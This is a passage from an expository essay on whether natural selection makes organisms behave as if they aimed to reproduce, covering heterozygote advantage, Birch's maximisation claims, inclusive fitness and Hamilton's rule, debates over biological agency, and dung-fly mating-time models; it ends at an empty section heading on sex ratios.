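The sickle-cell allele causes severe anaemia in people who inherit two copies, but one copy protects against malaria. Suppose that in a region with malaria, fitness is 0.9 for people with two ordinary alleles, 1 for people with one of each (heterozygotes), and 0.2 for people with two sickle-cell alleles. Geneticists call this pattern heterozygote advantage.

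While the sickle-cell allele is rare, nearly every copy is in a heterozygote, so it spreads. As it becomes more common, more of its copies are in people who have two of them and therefore have anaemia. If its frequency is *q* and people mate at random, the average fitness of its bearers is (1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*. The average for bearers of the ordinary allele is 0.9(1 − *q*) + *q*. The frequencies stop changing when these averages are equal, which happens when *q* is one-ninth, or about 0.11. About 79% of people then have two ordinary alleles, 20% have one of each and 1% have two sickle-cell alleles. Mean fitness is about 0.91.

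An agent choosing its own genotype would take one ordinary allele and one sickle-cell allele, and if everyone had that genotype, mean fitness would be 1. Selection can't keep a population there, because on average a quarter of these people's children would have two ordinary alleles and another quarter would have two sickle-cell alleles. Mean fitness would drop to 0.775 in one generation, and selection could raise it again only to 0.91. That shortfall is modest, but four people in five would lack the best genotype, so a biologist who predicted people's genotypes by asking what would be best for them would usually be wrong.

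Birch uses this case to test Grafen's links. The links hold, but they apply to the wrong states. Once gene frequencies settle, there is still scope and potential for selection in Grafen's sense, because people who resist malaria do better than others. A population of only heterozygotes has neither, although its next generation will include homozygotes again. Grafen has admitted that the way the links hold here seems to contain "an element of evasion".

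The biologist Peter Hammerstein offered a different defence in 1996, based on mutation. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar. Genetic details hold it up at several temporary stops before it reaches a final stop, which depends mainly on which traits work best. The sickle-cell balance would be a temporary stop. Given the fitnesses above, a new allele that protected all its bearers from malaria and gave none of them anaemia would at first spread by about 10% a generation. But such a mutation has to occur, and the malaria has to last long enough for it to take over. The geneticists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman expect a population in a newly colonised habitat, for example, to be near a temporary stop.

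### When the best trait depends on what others do

The forest shows another limit on optimisation, which biologists call frequency dependence. The fitness of a tall tree depends on how many other trees are tall. A chooser who controlled the whole forest would keep every tree short, but one who controlled a single tree would make it tall, since among tall neighbours a short tree leaves 4 offspring and a tall one 6. Each tree in the final forest therefore has the height that gives it the most offspring, given the heights of the others, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. It makes sense to treat each tree as an agent, but not the forest as a whole.

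Sometimes there is no such resting point. Suppose a population contains three types that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Whichever type is common, another does better and starts to replace it, so the population can cycle indefinitely. Each type outbreeds the one it replaces, but the organisms get no closer to an optimum.

Frequency dependence can even bring a population to a point where its mean fitness is at a minimum. Slightly different mutants then do better than the rest, and the population may split into two. In 1964, P. A. P. Moran used a model of two interacting genes to show that selection can also lower mean fitness without frequency dependence. This can happen because offspring inherit a new mixture of their parents' genes, and a gene that helped the parent in one combination may do harm in another.

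### Birch's four claims about maximisation

Biologists who disagree about whether natural selection maximises fitness are often discussing different claims. In *Fitness maximization*, Birch distinguishes four. Each is about either a population's average fitness or each individual's own fitness, and about either where evolution stops or which way it moves.

| Claim | Birch's verdict |
|---|---|
| A population is at a stable resting point if and only if its average fitness is at a peak (MAX-A) | Holds in simple models of one gene with constant fitnesses. Extremely dubious with several genes, and rarely true under frequency dependence |
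| When a population is not at rest, selection reliably raises its average fitness (MAX-B) | Fails in the same conditions, and Fisher's theorem does not rescue it |
| A population is at a stable resting point if and only if every individual has the fittest feasible trait (MAX-C) | False of temporary stops such as the sickle-cell balance. Tenable for final stops, if "fittest" means fittest given what others do |
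| When a population is not at rest, selection reliably moves it towards that state (MAX-D) | Theory does not establish it. It depends on mutation and on how fast the environment changes |

According to Birch, none of these claims implies any of the others. For instance, the sickle-cell example agrees with the claim about average fitness at equilibrium, because 0.91 is the highest mean fitness that any frequency of the allele can give when people mate at random. But it conflicts with the corresponding claim about individuals, because most people lack the best genotype.

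The idea that organisms act as if they aimed to reproduce belongs with the two claims about individuals. It depends on the claim about resting points being at least roughly true. To be useful for organisms alive today, it also depends on populations having come close to those resting points, which is where general theory helps least. Birch concludes only that theoretical population genetics has not supported the four claims, not that all four are false.

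### Optimality as a research method

Behavioural ecologists seldom know which genes underlie the behaviour they study. They bet that they can work out how it evolved anyway, which Grafen called the "phenotypic gambit". Birch thinks this bet is reasonable if biologists want hypotheses worth testing, and that they then don't need a theorem to justify it. But if they expect a model of the best trait to give them knowledge by itself, they will sometimes be right only by luck, because the genetics happened to allow that trait to evolve.

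Gardner is less apologetic about calculating optima. In Gardner's account, evolutionary biologists want to explain why traits differ between individuals, populations or species, and rarely worry about whether a particular trait is perfect. Calculating the optimum gives them a definite prediction to test. In the forest model, for example, height is an advantage because trees shade each other, so one would expect trees to be shorter where they grow far apart. A biologist can check this without believing that any tree has the ideal height. But calculating an optimum requires naming an agent and a goal, since a trait can only be best for something.

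Birch also suggests reversing the sceptical argument. If selection produces the best available trait only in special conditions, then a population with such a trait has probably met those conditions. Biologists could then look for evidence that the population's past included conditions such as a particular mating system or genes that mutation could easily rearrange.

These replies defend the method well, but they weaken the claim that reproduction is every organism's goal. The claim no longer follows from the theory of natural selection, so biologists have to justify it trait by trait. Failed predictions are also hard to interpret. If a bird lays fewer eggs than the model predicts, the biologist may have chosen the wrong goal, but genetics may also have prevented the predicted number from evolving, the environment may have changed recently, or the bird may have had fewer options than the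 model allowed. A modeller who always blames the genetics can keep any goal, just as an observer can always explain why the mouse walked towards the cat by attributing a new desire to the mouse.

### Unity of purpose

A trait can also be excellent at promoting something other than the reproduction of the organism that has it, so Okasha requires unity of purpose before treating an organism as an agent. The idea comes from human agency. A person's goals have to fit together reasonably well, and the person's actions have to further them. If there is too much conflict, we cannot say what the person is trying to do.

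In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer sperm, and all their offspring are daughters. Suppose a normal male has 100 offspring and passes its X chromosome to the 50 daughters, while a male with the sperm-killing X has only 80 offspring but passes that chromosome to all of them. The second male has a fifth fewer offspring but passes on 60% more copies of its X chromosome, so the sperm-killing X can spread. Although the fly's courtship helps it reproduce, its sperm-killing reduces the number of offspring it has. Okasha warns that biologists who study the fly's sperm while assuming the fly is a fully unified agent "will not understand what they see".

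An ant infected with a liver fluke is similarly divided, since its foraging benefits the ant but its evening climb benefits the fluke. Okasha compares the fly and the ant to a person with conflicting goals.

Okasha's third case is a hypothetical gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Suppose half of a litter of eight carry the gene, and half of the pups would normally survive, leaving four survivors, two of them with the gene. If the mother kills the four pups without it, and the extra milk raises the others' chance of survival to three-quarters, three pups survive and all of them carry the gene. The killing therefore leaves one more surviving pup with the gene, but one fewer surviving pup overall. Okasha likens this to a person who acts against their own goal, and adds that the case is less far-fetched than it sounds.

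The female rats that kill their malformed pups do something very similar, but their killing benefits the mother. An observer who saw only the killing could not tell the two cases apart, because they differ in why the behaviour spread.

These conflicts are limited partly because meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is usually fair, meaning that each of a parent's two alleles has an even chance of getting into each egg or sperm. An allele that can't improve these odds can spread only by helping the organism have more offspring, which also helps the organism's other genes.

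When a gene spreads at the expense of others in the same organism, genes that suppress it tend to evolve. In the fly example, an allele on another chromosome reaches only 40 offspring instead of 50, so a mutation that disables the sperm-killer has an advantage. Among other safeguards, offspring in many species inherit structures such as mitochondria from only one parent, which prevents two lineages from competing inside the same cells. Okasha thinks such mechanisms work well enough for most organisms to come close to unity of purpose.

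Grafen's proofs assume fair meiosis, so they presuppose much of this unity. Unity also does not guarantee the best trait. In the sickle-cell example, most people lack the best genotype even though meiosis transmits the allele fairly.

Okasha mentions a conflict between genes that might affect human psychology. Some genes act differently depending on which parent they came from, and the father's genes aren't passed on when the mother has children by another man. The biologist Robert Trivers inferred that people have "a paternal self and a maternal self", which are often in conflict. Okasha considers this interesting but speculative.

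Biologists attribute functions to traits one at a time, so they can talk about functions without assuming that an organism's traits all serve the same end. The function of killing Y-bearing sperm is to spread the X chromosome, and the function of courtship is to win mates. Both statements are true of the same fly, even though the traits work against each other. But a goal belongs to the whole animal, so saying that the fly's overall goal is to reproduce implies that its traits are means to that end, which is false of the sperm-killing.

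Okasha compares this to the difference between a person and a brain region. The visual cortex processes information, but the person sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. Attributing goals is therefore riskier than attributing functions, but it conveys more when correct. A list of the functions of a bird's wings, song and nest-building leaves out that they all contribute to the same end.

### Darwinian paranoia

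The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 that biologists should be much warier of what he called agential thinking. *Agential thinking* (Veit 2021) defines this as modelling an entity or process as "making a choice in order to achieve a goal". Godfrey-Smith also used a harsher term from the writer Richard Francis, "Darwinian paranoia", for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. He thinks that the mental tools humans have for dealing with other people's plans are hard to stop using once we start. Veit cites a 1944 experiment in which the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed adults a film of a circle and two triangles moving in and out of a large square, and the viewers attributed intentions to the shapes.

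Godfrey-Smith argues that the language of agents gave people a mistaken idea of what evolution requires, and his main example is Richard Dawkins's idea of the selfish gene. Natural selection doesn't need anything to last for thousands of generations. It is enough for offspring to resemble their parents, even if every individual is unique. But if evolution is seen as the pursuit of a goal over thousands of generations, whatever pursues the goal has to last that long. Organisms die, so Dawkins turned to genes, which persist as copies.

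*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) reviewed Godfrey-Smith's book. Dennett admired most of the book but defended agential thinking as a use of the intentional stance. He had expected "a parade of Bad Examples" of such thinking misleading biologists, but found none. He also noted that Godfrey-Smith himself wrote about groups "dealing with" a "problem". Dennett saw no need for a firm line between real and metaphorical agents, and pointed out that thinking about strategies is as useful to biologists who study molecules as it is to those who study animals.

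Godfrey-Smith replied that he did not object to adaptation or optimality models, only to the idea that evolution itself is a contest between agents. This narrows the dispute considerably, since a biologist can calculate the best time for a plant to flower without believing that evolution is such a contest.

According to Veit, Okasha accepts treating organisms as agents when they have unity of purpose, but rejects treating natural selection as an agent because this suggests that evolution is heading towards ever higher fitness. Selection can in fact lower average fitness, as in the forest, where it cuts the average number of offspring from 10 to 6.

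Veit tries to provide the bad examples that Dennett asked for. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* normally floats freely in broth, but some mutants produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where they get more oxygen. Other mutants then stop making glue but still get the oxygen. Biologists called them cheats, and when they multiply, the mat collapses. In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the cheats could also help the group reproduce, because they can leave a doomed mat and found new ones. In an experiment published in 2014, Rainey and colleagues found that groups whose life cycle included cheats had higher fitness than groups from which the researchers removed them.

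Veit argues that the word "cheat" had made this possibility hard to see, because people assume that cheating is a problem to solve. A second example is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose starving cells form clumps in which some survive as spores. One cheating strain couldn't make spores without help from others, and in the laboratory it destroyed the cooperation it relied on. It then mutated into a strain that could make spores alone, which came to dominate. The biologist Corina Tarnita recommends neutral terms such as "producers" and "non-producers".

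These examples show that a loaded word can mislead, but they are weaker evidence against treating organisms as agents. Rainey and Kerr kept the word "cheats" in the title of the paper that proposed the cells' new role. Veit admits that the mistake may have been calling these particular cells cheats, rather than thinking in terms of agents at all. A biologist could have arrived at Rainey and Kerr's idea by asking what a mat would need to reproduce, which is an agential question.

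Gardner gives a psychological argument for agential thinking. People who are stumped by a logical problem often solve it at once when someone rephrases it in terms of agents with goals, so biologists who think this way should notice patterns they would miss by looking only at gene frequencies. Veit replies that biologists can safely describe ants and bees as agents because they already understand how these insects' social behaviour evolved, and at that stage the description may do little more than summarise what they know. Gardner has the better argument here, since a way of thinking can help biologists find an explanation even if they don't need it afterwards. But Veit's evidence comes from two species of bacteria and Gardner's from a general fact about human reasoning, so neither shows whether agential thinking has helped biologists more often than it has misled them.

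## What the goal would be: survival, offspring or copies of genes

A biologist who treats a bird as an agent has to name the quantity the bird supposedly maximises. "Reproduction" is too vague. It could mean having as many offspring as possible, having descendants in the distant future, or spreading one's genes by any route, and these goals can favour different behaviour. Survival is also a candidate, since most of what an animal does on an ordinary day helps keep it alive.

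### Survival

Survival can't be the overall goal, because many organisms give it up to breed. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically in their one breeding season that they become anaemic, pick up many parasites and bleed from the gut. They die soon after. Males that a researcher kept from mating lived longer. Pacific salmon and annual plants also breed once and die.

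The goal of reproduction explains both why the marsupial looks after itself for most of its life and why it stops. One could say instead that these organisms aim to survive until the breeding season, but to predict when that aim ends, a biologist has to work out when breeding starts to yield more offspring than waiting.

### Number of offspring

The number of offspring is a better candidate, but it doesn't account for the behavior of sterile workers. In many colonies of ants and termites, most individuals never breed. A sterile worker will have no offspring whether it feeds larvae or sits still, so the goal of having as many as possible can't explain why it feeds the larvae.

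The number of offspring is also a misleading measure when good and bad years affect the whole population at once. Suppose an annual plant comes in a risky type and a steady type, and wet and dry years are equally common. A risky plant leaves 3 offspring in a wet year and 0.3 in a dry one, an average of 1.65. A steady plant leaves 1.2 in a wet year and 1.0 in a dry one, an average of 1.1. If plants maximised their average number of offspring, we would expect to find the risky type.

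But each year's growth factor multiplies the number of plants left from the year before. One wet year and one dry year turn 1,000 risky plants into 900 and 1,000 steady plants into 1,200. After ten wet and ten dry years, in any order, there are about 350 risky plants and 6,200 steady ones. The average yearly growth is the geometric mean of the growth factors, which for two years is the square root of their product. For the risky type it is √(3 × 0.3), or about 0.95, so the type shrinks by about 5% a year. For the steady type it is √(1.2 × 1.0), or about 1.10, so the type grows by about 10% a year.

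The ordinary average is misleading because a few lucky runs dominate it. Over two years, a risky plant's line has four equally likely outcomes. It multiplies by 9 in one, by 0.9 in two and by 0.09 in the other. The average is 2.72, but the line shrinks in three of the four outcomes.

The steady type wins only because all the plants face the same weather. If half of the risky plants landed on wet ground every year and half on dry, 1,000 of them would leave 1,650 offspring, and the risky type would take over, even though each plant's prospects would be the same as before. So the best strategy for a plant depends on whether other plants of its type fail in the same years, which its expected number of offspring doesn't show.

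Biologists deal with this by measuring the long-run growth of a type. Lehmann and Rousset (2020) use the geometric growth rate of a mutant allele while it is rare, which they call "invasion fitness". This predicts which type will spread, but it is an awkward goal for an individual, because an annual plant, for example, lives through only one year and so has no geometric mean of its own.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

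The biologist W. D. Hamilton solved the problem of sterile workers in 1964 by changing which offspring count. An individual's inclusive fitness starts from the number of adult offspring it would have if its neighbours neither helped nor harmed it. One then adds every effect of its behaviour on anyone's number of offspring, multiplied by its relatedness to whoever is affected. Relatedness, *r*, measures genetic similarity. It is 1 between an individual and itself, ½ between full siblings, ¼ between half-siblings and 0 between an individual and a random member of the population.

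Hamilton's rule follows from this definition. If a behaviour reduces the actor's offspring by *c* and gives a relative *b* extra offspring, selection favours it when *rb* > *c*. Suppose a bird can either raise one more chick of its own or help its full sister raise three more. Helping has a weighted benefit of ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one chick the bird gives up, so selection favours helping. If the two birds were half-sisters, the benefit would be only ¼ × 3 = 0.75, and selection would favour raising its own chick.

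The weights come from counting copies of genes. Each of the bird's own chicks has a 1/2 chance of inheriting a given rare gene from it. The bird's full sister has a 1/2 chance of carrying the same gene, and if she does, each of her chicks has a 1/2 chance of inheriting it, so the chance for a niece is 1/4. Three nieces therefore carry 0.75 copies on average, compared with 0.5 for one of the bird's own chicks.

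Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, write the same idea as a formula:

*W* = *w̄* + (β₀ + β₁*r*)Δ*z*

Here *w̄* is the population's average number of offspring, and Δ*z* is how much more of the behaviour this individual shows than average. Each extra unit of the behaviour changes the individual's own number of offspring by β₀ and its partner's by β₁. If each unit of help reduces the helper's offspring by *c* and increases its partner's by *b*, then β₀ = −*c* and β₁ = *b*, so helping more than average raises inclusive fitness exactly when *rb* > *c*.

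The formula also covers behaviour that doesn't look like help. Wild and West apply it to offspring that risk their lives by leaving home. In the simplest version, each site has room for one adult, which dies after producing many offspring identical to itself, and half of the offspring that leave die on the way. An offspring that cared only about its own survival or its own young would stay, since leaving halves its chances. Yet the formula balances only when two-thirds of the offspring leave. Half of the competitors at each site were then born there, so when one more offspring leaves, half of its chance of winning the home site passes to its siblings. That exactly makes up for the half it loses on the journey.

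### Counting the same offspring twice

People often define inclusive fitness as an individual's own offspring plus its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. E. O. Wilson gave a definition of this kind in his 1975 book *Sociobiology*, and Grafen pointed out in 1982 that it counts some offspring twice.

Suppose a rare gene makes a bird give up one offspring so that its full siblings have 1.5 more between them. Hamilton's rule gives ½ × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25, so the gene should decline. Counting the offspring of the gene's carriers gives the same result. Each carrier loses one by helping, but gains 0.75 on average from its siblings' help, since each sibling has a one-half chance of carrying the gene.

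The mistaken definition starts with this −0.25, which already includes the help the bird received, and then adds 0.75 for the help it gave. The total is +0.5, which wrongly implies that the gene will spread. In general, the mistaken definition gives *b* − *c* instead of the correct ½*b* − *c*, because it counts each extra chick twice, once for the bird that raised it and once for the bird that helped.

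Either way of counting is correct by itself. Counting the offspring that carriers have, including those they have because of their relatives' help, gives what biologists call neighbour-modulated fitness. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that it predicts changes in gene frequency under a wider range of conditions than inclusive fitness does. But they reject it as a goal because the organism doesn't control it.

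To see why control matters, suppose the siblings gain 3 offspring instead of 1.5. Carriers now have half an offspring more than other birds on average, so the gene spreads. But no bird gains offspring of its own by helping. If one carrier stopped, its siblings would still help it, and it would have one more offspring. An agent that wanted offspring of its own would therefore never help. Selection favours the gene that makes birds help, as an agent that wanted inclusive fitness would.

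### Do individuals maximise inclusive fitness?

In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita attacked inclusive fitness theory together with E. O. Wilson, once one of its main supporters. Woodford (2019) reports in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that 137 biologists signed one of the replies. Birch (2017) notes in *The inclusive fitness controversy* that both sides agree that relatives affect each other's evolution but disagree about whether Hamilton's concepts explain it.

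Part of the quarrel concerns the most general version of Hamilton's rule, in which biologists fit a linear model to data on behaviour and offspring and take *b* and *c* from its slopes. This version is true of any population, but Birch accepts the critics' complaint that it predicts nothing. It is like saying that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes. Birch still finds it useful for sorting explanations, because if a trait leaves its bearer with fewer offspring and has spread by selection among organisms, the explanation must involve benefits to relatives.

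A straight line can also describe the facts badly. If a little help raises the number of offspring and a lot of help lowers it, a single slope hides both effects. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) derives a family of rules with extra terms for such cases. The mathematician Benjamin Allen welcomed the result in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025), but pointed out that van Veelen's method, like the straight-line version, requires knowing the outcome of selection in advance. So neither version shows that animals behave as if they had a goal.

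The more serious objection is that an individual may not have an inclusive fitness at all. Hamilton's definition credits each offspring to the individual that caused it, which works only if the effects of different individuals add up. If two hunters catch more together than the sum of what each would catch alone, there is no clear way to divide the credit for the extra food. In Birch's example, an animal that gives an alarm call reveals its position to a predator, and so benefits less from other animals' calls. The value of a call then depends on the receiver's behaviour as well as the caller's. Allen and Nowak concluded in 2016 that "there is no inclusive fitness at the level of the individual". Grafen, one of the concept's strongest defenders, had already conceded that adding up effects is "not in general a realistic assumption".

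The defence is that the effects are nearly additive when the behaviours differ very little. Suppose most animals call with some probability, and mutants are one percentage point more likely to call. The extra calling changes the caller's and its neighbours' prospects in proportion to 0.01. The troublesome interaction happens only when two mutants both make an extra call, so it is proportional to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is small enough to ignore. *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, the paper in which Lehmann and Rousset use invasion fitness, similarly concludes that individuals do not, in general, behave as if each were maximising its own inclusive fitness. Under weak selection they appear to, as a first approximation, provided that everyone else does too.

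Hamilton had an independent reason for this assumption, which critics call convenient. Fisher had compared adaptation to focusing a microscope by turning a knob at random. A tiny turn has nearly an even chance of improving the focus, while a large one will probably overshoot. The geneticist H. Allen Orr later showed that large steps matter more than Fisher thought while a population is far from the optimum, and that the steps get smaller as it approaches. This fits the idea of an as-if goal fairly well, because the approximation is best for organisms already close to the best available design. It is less reliable for the early stages of a new trait.

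Birch concludes that inclusive fitness is the standard for judging whether a small change is an improvement. Levin and Grafen accept this conclusion but argue that studying social behaviour would be almost impossible without inclusive fitness. A field biologist can estimate costs, benefits and relatedness without knowing which genes are involved.

### Folk inclusive fitness

In 2019 the biologists Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions raised a different problem by imagining a species that breeds in pairs, in which one partner has two offspring and the other has to help. Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness removes the effects of neighbours, and this breeder would have no offspring without its partner's help. Fromhage and Jennions took this to mean that a breeder's inclusive fitness is 0 and a helper's is 2*r*, so everyone should prefer to help. They found this absurd and proposed "folk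 inclusive fitness", which counts all of an individual's own offspring as well as its weighted effects on relatives.

Wild and West answer that Hamilton's definition removes only the differences between an individual's neighbours and the average. An animal that switches from breeding to helping loses 2 offspring and gains 2*r* through its partner, so it loses overall unless the two are genetically identical. Inclusive fitness therefore favours breeding, as common sense suggests. By the same reasoning, a queen termite with a million workers has about a million times the inclusive fitness of one worker.

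Folk inclusive fitness also appears to repeat the double-counting error. Fromhage and Jennions knew this and proposed correcting it by comparing the individual's total with what it would have been if that individual alone had behaved differently. We can apply this to the bird that gives up one offspring to give its siblings 1.5, assuming it would otherwise have two. If it helps, its own offspring number 2 − 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, and its help adds 0.75, for a total of 2.5. If it alone refuses, its total is 2.75. Helping therefore lowers the total by 0.25, the same answer Hamilton's rule gave.

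Wild and West conclude that the new measure adds an error and then subtracts it. They have the stronger argument about Hamilton's definition. But their reply also makes inclusive fitness less like a score that an animal could try to raise, because it is a comparison between what the animal does and what it would do if it behaved like the average member of its population.

### The survival of DNA

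Richard Dawkins attributed the goal to genes instead of organisms. On this view, life maximises the survival of DNA, meaning copies of it rather than any particular molecule. Genes are "replicators", and an organism is a temporary "vehicle" for them. This accounts for the marsupial that dies after mating, the worker that never breeds, and even the sperm-killing X chromosome in fruit flies, which spreads although it reduces the number of offspring a fly has.

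For most traits, DNA survival and inclusive fitness favour the same behaviour, because Hamilton's weights already count copies of genes. The two goals differ when genes in the same body would gain from different behaviour. *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig* describes one such case, in which a young animal's genes from its father favour taking more food from the mother than its genes from the mother do. The goal of DNA survival then does not determine how much the young animal should beg, because some of its DNA would benefit from more begging and some from less.

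It is also doubtful that a gene can have a goal. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose testing candidates by moving them elsewhere in their normal environment and checking whether they can still maintain themselves and reproduce. Most organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies, such as honeybee colonies whose hives are moved by beekeepers. A human gene fails because the cell will copy it only if it is at a suitable place in a larger piece of DNA. Some retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that code for the proteins needed to copy them to other places in the genome, pass. So the survival of DNA describes the result of selection well, but most genes couldn't pursue it as a goal.

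### Accounts that give reproduction no special place

Some philosophers derive an organism's goals from how it keeps itself going now, rather than from what helped its ancestors reproduce. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, start from the fact that a living body continually rebuilds the parts that sustain it. The heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body, including the liver and lungs, needs this to maintain itself. A heart that pumps too slowly is failing by the standard of the body it belongs to, and we can see this without knowing how it evolved.

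Barandiaran and Rama extend this to behaviour. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. In an animal with many habits, each depends on others, and the animal's goals belong to this network. Behaviour counts as goal-directed only if the animal starts it in relation to a goal, adjusts it when something interferes, and then stops on success, persists or gives up in a way that makes sense given the goal. These conditions don't involve offspring, so a sterile mule can have goals just as a horse can. But *Antechinus* is a hard case for any account based on self-maintenance, because mating, the male's most vigorous goal-directed behaviour, destroys his body.

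The neo-Aristotelian philosophers Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot look at the typical life of a species. An observer can recognise chewing as part of eating only by knowing how it fits into the way such animals feed and grow. Warblers migrate to reach places with more insects, and a warbler that stays behind and starves has failed at something warblers do. Foot also warned against inferring an individual's purpose from the purpose of its activity. Plants grow upwards to reach the light, but Foot thought it "fanciful" to say that a honeysuckle is trying to do this.

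Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, uses this approach to argue that biology can't name an ultimate aim. If every activity needs a further purpose, then so does reproduction, and Woodford thinks Dawkins's replicators appeal to people partly because they seem to supply one. Woodford also sees no reason to single out reproduction as the one activity that everything else serves and that serves nothing further. Finding insects fully explains the purpose of warblers' migration, and an organism can function well without ever breeding. Woodford thinks people are tempted to treat reproduction as the individual's own final aim because selection depends on reproductive success.

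Woodford is right that an explanation can stop at the insects, but it can't always stop there when activities conflict. We can list what warblers do, including feeding, avoiding hawks and raising young, but we can't tell from the list how much danger a warbler should accept to feed its chicks. To predict that, we need a common measure of the risk and the food, and inclusive fitness provides one. Woodford could reply that the measure is only a tool for prediction, a use Woodford describes as compatible with the neo-Aristotelian view. So the argument counts against the claim that reproduction is literally the organism's final purpose, but not against the claim that organisms behave as if it were.

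The philosophers Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini treat survival and inclusive fitness as goals of living things in general, and allow creatures with minds to have further goals of their own. Their view fits human life better than one with a single goal, but it too needs a way to settle conflicts between goals.

### The dispute over biological agency

The view that organisms literally have goals of their own has grown into a movement in biology. Three of its members, the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh, defined agency in 2022 as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to conditions. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) illustrates the idea with a hare chased by a fox. Genes may make hares cautious, but the hare has to use what it sees and has learned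 to decide whether to run left or right. The essay concludes that the hare is genuinely trying to escape, and that it had no such goal before the fox appeared.

Supporters add that such choices can influence evolution. If some animals start eating a new plant, selection may favor descendants that digest it better, even though the first animals had no gene for eating it. Biologists have studied this effect for more than a century without calling it agency.

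James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne wrote the best-known critique, *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025). They argue that goal-directed behaviour is an adaptation, so selection explains why it exists and bodily mechanisms explain how it works. Adding that a wound heals because the organism has agency and wants to heal doesn't help a researcher explain why some wounds fail to heal. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that unless organisms can report their mental states, the claim that they devise their own goals can't be tested.

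Sultan replied that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood the proposal, in which agency is a physical, testable result of natural processes and involves no conscious desire or intention. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, also complains that the critique's target is too broad. These replies help answer the comparison with a mystical life force, but they make it harder to say what the concept adds. Okasha told Quanta that "agency" often seems to be just a fancy word for an organism's ability to vary its response, which biologists have always recognised. The Quanta essay is sympathetic to the idea but acknowledges that there is no proper theory of agency to guide research.

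Neither side gives much support to the claim that reproduction is the hare's own goal. Sultan and colleagues define agency in terms of persistence and function. DiFrisco takes a behaviour's goal to be the aspect of fitness it serves, and the running hare's goal is then to avoid being eaten. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who thinks all living organisms can act for reasons of their own, also focuses mainly on what an animal does next. A biologist can therefore accept that organisms are agents in the movement's sense and still think that reproduction is only an as-if goal.

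### What "self-reproduction" has to mean

Taken literally, Tyler's claim about "self-reproduction" is untrue even of most parents, since a child produced by sex gets only half its genes from each parent. The claim is defensible only if it means that organisms behave roughly as though they were maximising their inclusive fitness, compared with slightly different things they could have done. Where good and bad years affect every individual at once, it must also refer to the long-run growth of a type rather than the average number of offspring.

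This meaning is broad enough to include sterile workers, but it doesn't cover every organism that fails to breed. To gain by this measure, someone who gives up having two children to help a full sibling would have to help that sibling raise more than four extra children. Few celibates are likely to manage this. A couple who adopt an unrelated child instead of having their own do even worse, because caring for the child takes time and resources without helping a relative reproduce.

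## How well the assumption of a reproductive goal predicts animal behaviour

A biologist who thinks that an animal behaves as though it aimed to reproduce should be able to predict its behaviour, preferably quantitatively. Behavioural ecologists use optimality models to do this. They choose a measure of fitness, list the animal's options, and calculate how much each would raise or lower fitness by that measure. Then they compare the best option with what real animals do.

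### How long a dung fly should mate

Female yellow dung flies lay their eggs in fresh cattle dung, where males wait for them. After copulating, a male stands guard over the female while she lays, and then looks for another. The longer he copulates, the more sperm from the female's earlier mates he displaces, but the less time he has to find other females. The biologist Geoff Parker, who began studying the flies in the 1960s, therefore measured a male's success by the number of eggs he fertilised per minute.

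Parker had no genetic test of paternity, so he irradiated some of the males. Their sperm could still fertilise eggs, but those eggs did not hatch, so he could work out how many eggs each male had fertilised. Parker (2021) recalls in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications* that the last male to mate fertilised over 80% of the remaining eggs on average. A male's share rose the longer he copulated, though with diminishing returns.

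An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to a prediction. Suppose a male needs 160 minutes to find and guard each female, and each female has 100 eggs. He fertilises 60 of them if he copulates for 20 minutes, 80 in 40 minutes and 86 in 60 minutes. Including the searching and guarding, these options take 180, 200 and 220 minutes, so they yield 0.33, 0.40 and 0.39 eggs per minute, and 40 minutes is the best of the three. If searching and guarding took 400 minutes, 60 minutes would be best, because a male should fertilise more of each female's eggs when it takes longer to reach the next mating. Ecologists call the general argument the marginal value theorem, and they also use it to predict when an animal should leave a patch of food.

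A model that assumed a reproductive goal predicted that male flies should copulate for 42 minutes. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) gives the observed time as about 36 minutes. The prediction is about 17% too high, which is good for a quantity that could have been anything from seconds to hours. Besides the assumed goal, the model needed biologists' measurements of the flies' search times and the rate at which males gain fertilisations.

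The model did worse when biologists applied it to males of different sizes. Small males transfer sperm more slowly and lose more fights over females, so the model predicted that they would copulate for longer, which they do. But for the smallest males, it predicted considerably longer times than those observed. The model had assumed that a male's sperm go straight into the female's storage organs and push out an equal amount of older sperm. Researchers who examined tissue from mating flies and tracked sperm with isotope labels found that the sperm first enter a separate chamber, and that movements of the female's ducts then carry them into storage. Parker and Simmons kept the assumed goal but built this route into a simulation, and its predictions came close to the observed times for males of all natural sizes.

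### Hamilton's sex ratios

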